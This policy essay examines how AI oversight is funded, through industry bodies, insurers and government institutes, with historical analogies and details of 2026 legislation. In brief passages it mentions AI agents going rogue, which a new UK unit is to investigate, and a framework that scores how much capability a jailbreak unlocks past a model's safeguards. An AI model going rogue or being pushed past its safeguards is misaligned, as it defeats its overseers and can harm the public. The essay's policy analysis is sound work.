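The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* asks applicants to publish guidelines for managing severe risks, to show that their safety reviews can delay a launch, and to help fund the Forum for at least three years. The criteria include no inspections, ratings or penalties for companies that later ignore their own guidelines.

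The Forum mostly produces shared guidance. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026, on subjects such as securing AI agents and deciding when a model's biological knowledge calls for extra safeguards. Its latest project is a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards forbid. Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score each technique on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. The scale is a public good, but developers decide whether to publish the ratings or act on them.

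Members also benefit directly. In March 2025 they agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies have used the Forum to detect competitors who copy their models by training cheaper ones on their answers. US officials estimate that this copying costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work. Members gain financially from stopping this copying, so they have a reason to fund that work even if they don't care about the public good.

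### What the AI Safety Fund bought

The Forum's members and several donors announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million, and it has since grown to $12 million. The donors include the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor, so the companies gave only part of the money. If the four founding companies had paid all of it, each would have given $3 million, or 0.016% of the lowest annual capital spending figure.

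The AI Safety Fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in its second round in late 2025. That leaves less than $3 million, which the Frontier Model Forum is reserving for narrowly defined projects. More than 100 teams applied in the second round, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, so the field could probably have used more money.

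Some grants produced tools that others can use. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote 322 questions that test whether a model can help solve practical problems in virus research, and made them available to developers, regulators and academics. A good test is close to what economists call a best-shot good, where the benefit to everyone depends on the best single contribution, so even a small fund can be useful.

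The second round's projects deal with how AI models behave and what people can do with them, for example in hacking or biology. None of their titles mentions the companies' own conduct, such as their lobbying or whether they follow their own safety rules. The models of developer-funded oversight predict this skew, although the donors may have had the same priorities.

The fund has also become less independent. The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, ran it until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum now manages the fund itself, so an association run by the developers gives money to researchers who may later have to criticise those developers.

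Koivula and Tlaie propose a larger pool. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, so one company's contribution could match the entire existing fund. An independent non-profit would run the pool and choose the assessors. Factories in the Gujarat trial did not choose their own auditors either.

### Plans for a stronger AI body

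In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation, modelled on FINRA, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* quotes him as saying that its funding should "be substantial and likely mostly come from industry". Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar body.

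By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to go ahead without the government in setting up a body they planned to call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had originally wanted federal oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

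An AI version of FINRA without the government would lack much of what makes FINRA work. Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026) points out that federal law authorised FINRA and that the SEC must approve its rules. It says an AI version would also need a law, partly to protect the companies from accusations of collusion. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, has already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. His company competes with them, but the NASD's history shows why someone other than the largest members should approve the rules.

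### Conditions for checks that bite

| Body | Who bears the cost of a member's failure | Regulator | Hold over members | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | The whole industry, as well as the public | NRC can shut a plant | Ratings shown to other chief executives | Fewer unexpected shutdowns, but no comparison group |
| Responsible Care, 1990s | The industry after a disaster, neighbours for routine pollution | Environmental regulators, who did not enforce its codes | Expulsion, never used for breaking the codes | Probably fewer accidents, no faster cuts in pollution |
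| NASD before 1996 | Mostly investors | SEC, which acted after outsiders exposed the problem | Fines and expulsion | Weak enforcement against large dealers |
| Early boiler associations | Mostly the boiler's owner | German states, which later accepted their inspections | Loss of inspection and insurance | Grew into the TÜVs |
| Frontier Model Forum | The industry and the public after a disaster | None that enforces its guidance | None in its membership criteria | Guidance, information sharing and grants |

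Large companies that share a reputation have a reason to pay, but only to prevent failures that the public would notice and blame on all of them. Frontier developers have some of this incentive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses the damage that an "AI Three Mile Island" would do to their collective reputation. But these developers compete more directly than most utilities did in 1979, so one may gain customers from a competitor's smaller failures.

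An outside regulator gives companies a reason to heed the industry's inspectors. It also has to watch the industry body. The NASD, which policed securities dealers, had every power it needed, but its largest members still weakened it. The SEC acted only after two economists studied dealers' quotes. Outsiders have no comparable record of what happens inside AI companies, and an industry body that kept its ratings secret, as the nuclear industry's INPO does, would not give them one.

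An industry body's power to exclude companies works if they need to belong. An expelled securities dealer has to close, but a developer that left the Frontier Model Forum could go on selling the same models. Governments could change this by refusing to buy from companies outside the new body, or by making membership a legal condition of releasing a frontier model. Members could then also use exclusion against smaller competitors, which is a good reason to give the final decision to a public authority and let excluded companies appeal.

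So far the American government has asked for much less. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026 and to set minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027. Each company will pay the auditor that examines its models, just as Gujarat's factories paid their own auditors before the reform.

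## Case histories of insurers that paid for safety testing

A company that pays its own auditor may be glad if the auditor misses a fault, but an insurer that misses the same fault has to pay for any accident it causes. Insurers also pay for the accidents of thousands of clients, so a hazard too rare for any one client to study can cost an insurer money every month. An insurer can therefore be a large stakeholder even if none of its clients is.

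### When a test pays for itself

Suppose a $10 million test would show which electric heaters start fires, and insured losses would fall by $60 million a year if everyone acted on the results. Insurers have already set this year's premiums, so each keeps its share of the first year's savings. After that, competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers. An insurer with 10% of the market would save $6 million, so it won't pay for the test, but one with 20% would save $12 million and will.

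An insurer gains more from paying for safety tests if it can keep the results secret for three years and advise only its own clients. Its rivals' losses stay high, so premiums do too, and the insurer keeps what it saves on its clients' claims for all three years.

| Insurer's market share | Its gain if it publishes | Its gain if it keeps the results secret | Losses prevented in three years if it publishes | Losses prevented in three years if it doesn't |
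|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6 million | $18 million | $180 million | $18 million |
| 20% | $12 million | $36 million | $180 million | $36 million |

Keeping the results secret gives even the small insurer a reason to pay, but society loses most of the benefit. Ten insurers of that size could instead pay $1 million each for a published test, though they would need an association or something similar to prevent free riding.

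Trout notes that preventing losses can also make cover cheap enough to attract new customers, and that clients who agree to take precautions show the insurer that they are good risks.

### Boilers and electrical fires

In the 1860s, steam boilers in the United States were exploding about once every four days, and many people considered the explosions acts of God. According to Carrier Management (2023), a club of business and civic leaders in Hartford, Connecticut, thought better standards and regular inspections could prevent most explosions. In 1866 its members founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which offered insurance partly to encourage owners to accept inspections.

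The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company was the only boiler insurer in the United States for its first 17 years, according to *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper Fitch wrote for the company's fiftieth anniversary. During those years, no rival could use what the company learned to undercut its prices. By the time Fitch was writing, 13 companies sold boiler insurance, and inspection took about half of premium income. In 1915, inspectors found 178,992 defects and classed 22,077 of them as dangerous. Fitch warned that any insurer trying to save much on inspection risked a proportionally larger rise in losses.

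An inspection mostly benefits the boiler's owner, but the company's standards were a public good because anyone could follow them without buying a policy. The company, now called HSB, says its standards quickly became the usual specifications for designing, making and maintaining boilers.

Nobody measured how many explosions this prevented. Hartford's own records, published in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* in 1881, list 170 explosions and 259 deaths in 1880. That is almost one every two days, but there were presumably far more boilers by then. Insurance did little for locomotive boilers because, Fitch reports, railways mostly didn't buy it. Fitch adds that explosions of these boilers seemed to decline after the federal government began to regulate their design and inspection.

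Insurers' incentive to prevent accidents also depended on what their policies covered. The earliest policies paid for damaged boilers, machinery and buildings, and later ones added deaths and injuries for which the owner was liable. In 1905 an explosion and fire in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and destroyed about $250,000 of property. An insurer that had sold one of the earliest policies would have had a financial reason to prevent the property damage but not the deaths.

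Fire insurers had a similar problem with electricity. They sent an engineer, William Henry Merrill, to examine the wiring at the Chicago world's fair of 1893, and with their backing he opened the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). It wrote safety standards and let manufacturers put its mark on products that passed. Manufacturers later took over the cost by paying for tests of their own products. Gujarat's factories paid their auditors in the same way, but UL has more to lose from leniency, because its mark is worth little if insurers and building inspectors stop trusting it.

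### Car crashes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is an American non-profit that crashes cars and publishes ratings of how well they protect the people inside. Three insurance associations founded it in 1959, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. Its *Member groups* lists more than 100 car insurers and two associations, which together provide all its support. Carmakers don't fund it, so they can't withhold money after a bad rating.

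By 2012 almost every new car did well in the institute's older frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. But about a quarter of the frontal crashes that still killed or seriously injured drivers of those cars involved only the front corner. The institute therefore added a "small overlap" test, in which a quarter of the car's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour. Most of the impact misses the main beams of the frame, so the rest of the structure has to absorb it.

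At first, only about 10% of cars earned the top rating of "good" in IIHS's small overlap front crash test, and 40% were rated "poor". By 2023 virtually every car was rated good, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). IIHS also compared ratings with driver deaths in frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020. Drivers of good cars were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor ones. The difference was 11% for "acceptable" cars and 5% for "marginal" cars, though *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* describes the 5% difference as not statistically significant.

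The study counted deaths, not injuries, and the institute was assessing its own programme. The researchers adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight, but cars with good ratings may also have had other new safety features. Crash records don't identify small overlap crashes, so the study compared deaths in all frontal crashes and probably understates the benefit in the small overlap crashes the test was designed for. IIHS's *About our tests* reports a larger effect for the older test, with drivers of good-rated cars 46% less likely to die in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle than drivers of poor-rated ones.

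Trout thinks car insurers could fund safety testing because a few of them can coordinate more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers. Compared with competing carmakers, they can also keep more of the benefit, and buyers are more likely to believe them. Insurers ran crash tests long before the federal government did, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. But Trout calls cooperation like this the exception among insurers.

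The heater example makes the institute look like a poor investment for insurers. Cars stay on the road for years, so a better design reduces losses slowly, and by the time most of the savings arrive, insurers will have passed them on to drivers. Insurers probably pay anyway partly because the cost to each is small when more than 100 share it, and perhaps also for public goodwill.

### Nuclear insurers

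Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and covers damage to American utilities' nuclear plants. It sells policies only to members of INPO, the industry's inspection body, and uses INPO's inspections in setting premiums. A utility with a badly run plant therefore pays higher premiums, in addition to its chief executive being embarrassed in front of peers. Utilities already fund the inspections through INPO, so NEIL's main contribution is to give them a financial incentive to do well on them.

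Another company, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), covers harm to other people and belongs to outside investors. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts each plant's premium according to an engineering score.

ANI was already insuring plants before the Three Mile Island accident. Trout admits that this gives sceptics a point, though nobody can know how many accidents there would have been without ANI. He takes the industry's later record as a sign that mutuals prevent accidents better than investor-owned insurers do. That comparison is weak because NEIL, a mutual, began at about the same time as INPO and stricter government rules, and it insures a different kind of loss from ANI.

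### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurers, who cover losses from hacking and data breaches, have a much poorer record on safety testing than the early boiler insurers, though their position seems much the same. They too have many clients with similar weaknesses and could gain by finding those weaknesses first.

Most cyber policies have low limits or exclude the largest attacks, even though customers want more cover. Because an insurer has little at stake on each policy, it can sell cheaply and learn about the risks from claims. Trout cites Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham, who concluded that new data tools had changed insurers' behaviour very little. He also cites Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers helped clients hire lawyers who hid damaging information about breaches. This can save an insurer money in court but make the next breach more likely, because nobody learns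 from the last one.

Some of the difficulty comes from the risk itself. Unlike the barrier in a car crash test, hackers adapt as defences improve, so test results go out of date. A company that strengthens its defences may also divert attackers to another company with the same insurer.

A few large insurers do sell big cyber policies and invest in modelling and prevention, and two consortiums have begun to pool data on losses. Trout also thinks that cyber insurers have priced the risk reasonably well overall. Pricing risk well keeps insurers solvent but doesn't necessarily make their clients safer.

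### Trout's conditions

Insured clients may take less care because someone else will pay for an accident, which economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer prevents more harm than this effect causes. Trout first asks whether an industry already has faulty incentives that an insurer could correct. If not, insurance at best leaves harm unchanged. He then asks whether the insurer has enough reason and ability to act.

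How much insurers do to prevent losses depends heavily on the size of the possible loss. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Similarly, studies of environmental insurance suggest that cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes increases it, while cover for catastrophes such as oil spills reduces them.

Insurers also do better with a few large clients, because they can afford to monitor them closely. Specialist insurers and mutuals tend to do more prevention than general insurers. Clear and strict liability helps too, because a company that must pay for harm regardless of fault saves less by hiding evidence of carelessness.

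Trout concludes that insurance could do a lot to prevent AI catastrophes that harm outsiders, but much less to prevent everyday faults. A developer whose chatbot invents facts loses customers, so it already has a reason to fix the problem. It gains few customers by preventing a disaster that may never happen, and its rivals can copy much of its safety research. Founders of fast-growing start-ups also tend to be overconfident. Trout's evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks is mostly anecdotal, such as press reports of rushed safety tests, but it fits the models of developers' incentives.

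Another of Trout's findings contradicts his earlier argument that the main problem was that developers could go bankrupt before paying their victims in full. He now estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of liability cover, an amount that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could pay themselves. He thought a claim of that size could bankrupt several start-ups, but his figures are from 2025 and the largest start-ups have since grown several times over. The case for insuring the richest developers therefore rests on having someone outside the company look for dangers and charge for them.

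### The case for compulsory cover

Developers who underestimate a risk won't buy enough insurance against it. They also share a reputation, so they gain from one another's caution. Trout therefore proposes a law requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialist insurer that they own together. The law would exclude routine risks and bar developers from using a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures.

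In the heater example, this insurer would have 100% of the market. It would keep all the savings from the insured losses it prevented, and no competitor could use its research to take its clients. Trout expects it to fund tests for dangerous capabilities and research on controlling untrustworthy AI agents, but not entirely new ways of building AI.

One argument for making AI developers pay premiums in advance comes from nuclear power. After 1975, American law required every reactor operator to contribute if another operator had a major accident, but only once the accident had happened. Operators still didn't set up an effective inspection body until after Three Mile Island. However, the accident itself may have mattered more than the timing of the payments.

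The companies that the insurer judged would also own it, and the largest of them could weaken it as the large securities dealers weakened the NASD. Trout also works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though he says it did not fund his research. But he has good reason to doubt that insurers will offer catastrophe cover without government intervention. They refused to cover nuclear power in its early days, and affordable terrorism cover disappeared after the attacks of September 2001.

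### AI cover in 2026

Many older business policies cover harm from AI because they don't mention it, which the industry calls "silent" cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and offences such as libel when they arise from generative AI, and the other two remove parts of that cover. According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big "I", the definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning system trained on data that can create content such as text, images or code, so it applies to practically every frontier model.

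The American law firm Fenwick finds that insurers who clarify their position on AI exclude it more often than they cover it. The insurer Berkley has gone further, with an "absolute" AI exclusion in policies that protect directors and professionals from lawsuits. It applies even when a client fails to notice AI-generated content from somebody else.

In July 2026, Joe Lam, who helped write the standard AI exclusions, said he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them (Insurance Journal, 2026). He argued that without exclusions insurers might turn some clients away. That is a fair defence, because the exclusions let a business keep the rest of its cover. But an insurer that excludes AI has no AI losses to prevent, so it has no stake in testing AI.

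Some insurers sell AI cover. Trout lists the start-ups Armilla AI, Testudo, AiShelter and AIUC, which combines insurance with a safety standard for AI agents. The established companies Chubb and Munich Re also offer it. An insurer that requires clients to meet a standard is following Hartford's example, but these products are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on safety. When Trout was writing in 2025, they covered only small and medium-sized product failures.

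Munich Re is also a reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers. Reinsurers have a larger stake in AI than most insurers because a flaw in one widely used model could lead to claims against many insurers at once. They could pay for tests or refuse to cover the risk. So far, Munich Re and Swiss Re have published warnings that insurers may be covering AI risks unintentionally, which encourages insurers to rewrite their policies.

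Evidence about losses from AI is scarce. Insurance Journal cites a study by the broker Gallagher in which AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and by 137% in 2025 alone. These figures count lawsuits, so they don't show what insurers paid. Patent, copyright and privacy claims made up a third of the lawsuits. If payments follow the same pattern, an insurer would have more reason to check what data a model was trained on than whether it could help someone make a weapon.

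### What insurers would leave out

The worst disasters are too large to insure. If a company can buy at most $20 billion of cover, an accident that does $500 billion of damage leaves 96% of the cost uninsured. Trout also says that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. These include some of the events that most worry AI researchers. Preventing smaller accidents may also prevent some larger ones if they share causes.

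Insurers are also poor at anticipating unfamiliar disasters. They did not account for the September 11 attacks or the long Covid-19 lockdowns, although governments did no better. Criminals can't insure themselves against the consequences of their crimes, so insurance does little to discourage deliberate misuse of AI. At most, it gives developers a reason to make misuse harder where the law holds them liable for it.

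Harms that take years to appear are a further problem. Workers inhaled asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, and many of the lawsuits came decades later. An underwriter who sells a policy covering such harms too cheaply may have retired before the claims arrive. AI's effects on children's education or on people's relationships could take just as long to appear.

Some harms will never lead to an insurance claim. If citizens gradually lose influence over their government, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, no one can claim for the loss, so premiums won't rise and insurers have no reason to measure the change. Insurance therefore doesn't provide a funder for scrutiny of developers' political power, which already lacked a natural one. Insurers might even benefit from some of that power, because a law that reduced developers' liability would cut claims on existing policies without making any model safer.

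## What governments spend on AI oversight and what they make others pay

Governments usually have to deal with the harms that insurers have no reason to study, such as citizens' loss of influence over their government. A government can make everyone within its borders contribute, through taxes or by ordering companies to do the work at their own cost. Since 2023, several governments have set up institutes to test frontier models, and some have begun to write developers' duties into law.

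### Money, staff and legal powers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best funded of these institutes. The country's science department, DSIT, allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 and later planned £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. The October 2026 Budget then added £120 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). If the government spreads this over the same four years, AISI will have about £90 million a year. In its accounts for 2025/26, DSIT reports that AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models and has over 100 technical staff.

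But AISI cannot make a developer do anything. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that AISI's work depends on voluntary cooperation. AISI may therefore not see a model before release, and a company may not act if AISI thinks the model is less safe than the company does.

The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a government technology fund brings its funding to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which adds that AISI has more than three times as many staff. CAISI's experts are well regarded, but no federal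 agency or developer has to listen to them. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

The European Commission's AI Office has had legal powers over developers since 2 August 2026, but it has few people to use them. It employs about 145 people, and Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that overseeing the most capable models will probably take more than 150. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit overseeing these models has 36 people. Hiring is slow because EU pay scales can't match what AI companies offer.

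GDP is a crude measure of a country's stake in AI oversight, but it allows a first comparison. The table uses rounded GDP figures of $30 trillion for the United States, $20 trillion for the EU and $4 trillion for Britain. The cost of the EU unit is based on an assumed €150,000 a year per official.

| Body | Funding per year | Staff in 2026 | What it can make developers do | Funding per $1 million of GDP |
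|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million in 2025/26; £60 million planned for 2026/27, before the extra £120 million | Over 100 technical staff | Nothing | About $20 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | About $15 million in 2026 | Less than a third of AISI's | Nothing | About 50 cents |
| EU AI Office, unit for the most capable models | Perhaps €5 million in 2026 | 36 | Hand over information, give access to models, reduce risks, withdraw a model, pay fines | About 30 cents |

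Canada gave its own institute C$50 million over five years when it opened in 2024, or roughly $3 a year for every $1 million of GDP. Relative to GDP, Britain spends about seven times as much as Canada and 40 times as much as the United States. The comparison leaves out any secret testing by intelligence agencies, which could be substantial in the United States.

### Whether any state would pay alone

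Britain would evidently pay for oversight of AI, since it already pays for most of the published government testing. According to the MPs' report, AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. AISI's £60 million would pay for itself by protecting one pound in every 600 of that gain. The £38 billion is the top of a range, and nobody knows how much of it depends on AISI, but there is a wide margin for error.

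Britain also benefits from AISI in ways other countries don't. TechUK, which represents technology companies, values AISI as a source of international influence, and the MPs hope Britain will export AI testing services. These national benefits make AISI an impure public good, which helps explain why a medium-sized country pays for it.

Much of the benefit of AISI's work goes abroad, because the work leads to repairs to American models and evaluators in other countries use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. On 1 December 2026, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that Prime Minister Andy Burnham was opening AISI's expertise to other countries.

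The United States has a GDP almost eight times Britain's and is home to most of the leading Western developers, so its stake should be larger on almost any measure. Olson's theory therefore predicts that the United States would pay and Britain would free-ride. Yet the American CAISI receives less than a fifth as much funding as Britain's AISI.

The US government might be holding back so that someone else will pay. In the logarithmic model, the actor with the largest stake gains from this only if the second-largest stake is more than about 37% as large. Measured by GDP, Britain's stake is about 13% of America's, so the US would not gain by leaving the work to Britain. The EU's stake is about two thirds of America's, but its 36 officials could hardly replace a full American programme.

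A more likely explanation is that the administration doesn't value the work highly, as happened with global health surveillance. According to Transformer, the White House removed CAISI's head, a former Anthropic researcher, in April 2026, four days after he started. The White House's hostility towards Anthropic was part of the reason.

Congress is more willing to pay, within limits. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would make CAISI permanent and give it $20 million a year. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing that CAISI needed closer to $100 million. He withdrew an amendment for that amount, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. According to Transformer's sources, a budget rule capped the bill at $20 million anyway.

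If the logarithmic model is roughly right, no state spends close to the efficient amount. In that model, a single payer pays the same share of the efficient amount as it has of the total stake. Britain produces about 3.5% of the world's GDP. If stakes are proportional to GDP and Britain's own stake justifies spending £60 million (about $80 million) a year, the efficient amount for the world is about $2.3 billion a year. The three bodies in the table together spend about $100 million a year, or 4% of that.

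The $2.3 billion is illustrative, because the British government may have misjudged its own stake and returns to testing may diminish at a different rate than assumed. It also covers spending by everyone, including developers. Anthropic's planned spending on its work with Accenture alone averages more than twice AISI's planned budget.

Governments could get closer by paying together. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The US government opposes international regulation of AI, so the body might have to start without the United States, where most of the companies are.

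### What governments choose to study

The British and American institutes both began with "safety" in their names. In February 2025 the British government replaced the word with "security" and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American government dropped "safety" that June. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and setting standards.

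The money follows the names. In Britain's October 2026 Budget, techUK counts more than £415 million for AI security:

- £165 million for protection against biological threats, including £100 million for a new laboratory
- £120 million for AISI
- £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in the country's computer systems
- £60 million for the first phase of a national cyber defence system

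The same Budget gave another £23 million to the AI Economics Institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) puts spending on research into how AI will reshape jobs and industry at £10 million a year. Workers' worries about AI are on the government's agenda, but the Budget gave about 18 times as much to security work to stop attacks as to studying those worries.

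Nothing on techUK's list funds research on how AI affects democratic institutions or the power of AI companies. Competition authorities and universities may study these subjects with their ordinary budgets. But a government has the same reason as a developer to avoid funding scrutiny of itself, such as scrutiny of how its police use AI.

Security spending responds to real events. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that, after the incidents of the summer, the Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue. Other countries could also learn from these investigations if the unit publishes them.

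AI companies are also paying for part of the British programme. OpenAI and Anthropic are providing up to £200 million in model credits and access for the biosecurity work, compared with £165 million from the government. Credits cost the companies less than their face value, but a laboratory that relies on their models still has some reason to stay on good terms with them. OpenAI has also given money to the Alignment Project, a research fund that AISI leads.

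The United States emphasizes competition with China as well as security. CAISI has published a comparison of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models with leading American ones. Maria Cantwell, one of the senators behind another bill to make CAISI permanent, said the bill would help the country lead in "AI-driven innovation and competitiveness" (MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*).

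In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. Taxpayers still fund the tests, but hospitals, smaller developers and other governments can no longer learn from them. Secrecy may be sensible when attackers would learn from a report what a model can do, though AISI publishes some of its findings.

Proposals for more work on AI's effects on jobs haven't become law. Senator Mark Warner wants to effectively tax the AI industry's data centres by directing revenue linked to their depreciation into a fund for retraining workers and improving workforce data, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

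The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of harms, requiring providers of the most advanced models to also deal with harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. With 36 officials, the AI Office has to choose which harms to focus on. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Dagens PS that the Commission must resist putting all its resources into cybersecurity and loss of control.

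### Europe's power to make companies pay

Governments can make companies pay for oversight instead of funding it from public budgets. The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. American and Chinese companies bear these costs too, because they want to sell in Europe.

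The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and order changes. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model or take it off the market, as tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reports.

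The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. The first covered the safety and security of models, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission hasn't named its recipients, but they reportedly included some of the most advanced developers. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If a developer's answers are inadequate, the Commission can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

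A regulator can send a letter cheaply, but it needs experts to judge the replies. According to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), the 36 officials enforcing the Act are likely to act mainly on complaints instead of checking companies systematically. The site also reports that eight think tanks asked the Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030. At €150,000 each, the extra 124 officials would cost under €19 million a year, far less than the fines they could impose.

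The Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The European MP Michael McNamara told Dagens PS that Washington might treat enforcement of the Act as an attack on American commercial interests, and the Trump administration has objected several times when EU digital rules affected American companies.

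Britain may seek similar powers. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October 2026 ministers proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let them inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. A month later the MPs' committee still listed the lack of a legal right to see models among ten gaps in British law. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause risky training and block a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The separation would let AISI's researchers keep working with developers while the new regulator issues orders.

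### Audit laws in American states and Congress

With no federal law on frontier models, American states have acted first. California's governor signed two bills in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. Connecticut and Virginia have taken steps towards similar systems, according to CNBC (2026).

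These laws help create trustworthy auditors, but developers also need a reason to hire them. NPR reported around the end of September that no law yet required outside evaluation. Illinois's SB 315 calls for annual independent audits from 2028. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the summer of 2026. It would require independent audits, continuing safety assessments and incident reports. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", so a bad audit could lead to a serious penalty. In Gujarat, accurate audits reduced pollution mainly at plants that faced serious penalties.

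The FRONTIER Act would have the government license the auditors. Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, a non-profit that helped draft the bill. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue might start "rubber-stamping stuff". But Gujarat's regulator also certified its auditors, and many of their reports were still false. Licensing would probably help less than taking the choice of auditor away from the company.

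Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the California bills, and OpenAI supports the verification bodies in the FRONTIER Act. They may be acting out of public spirit, or they may prefer one national system to many state ones. Compulsory audits would also raise costs for their smaller rivals.

A rival bill would have the government do the checking. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced in November. Before releasing a powerful model, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency access to it for 30 days, or 60 if the agency needed longer. The reviews would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

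If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Congress could therefore weaken the law without repealing it, by giving the reviewers too little money to finish on time. Without a deadline, though, an underfunded agency could hold up every new model.

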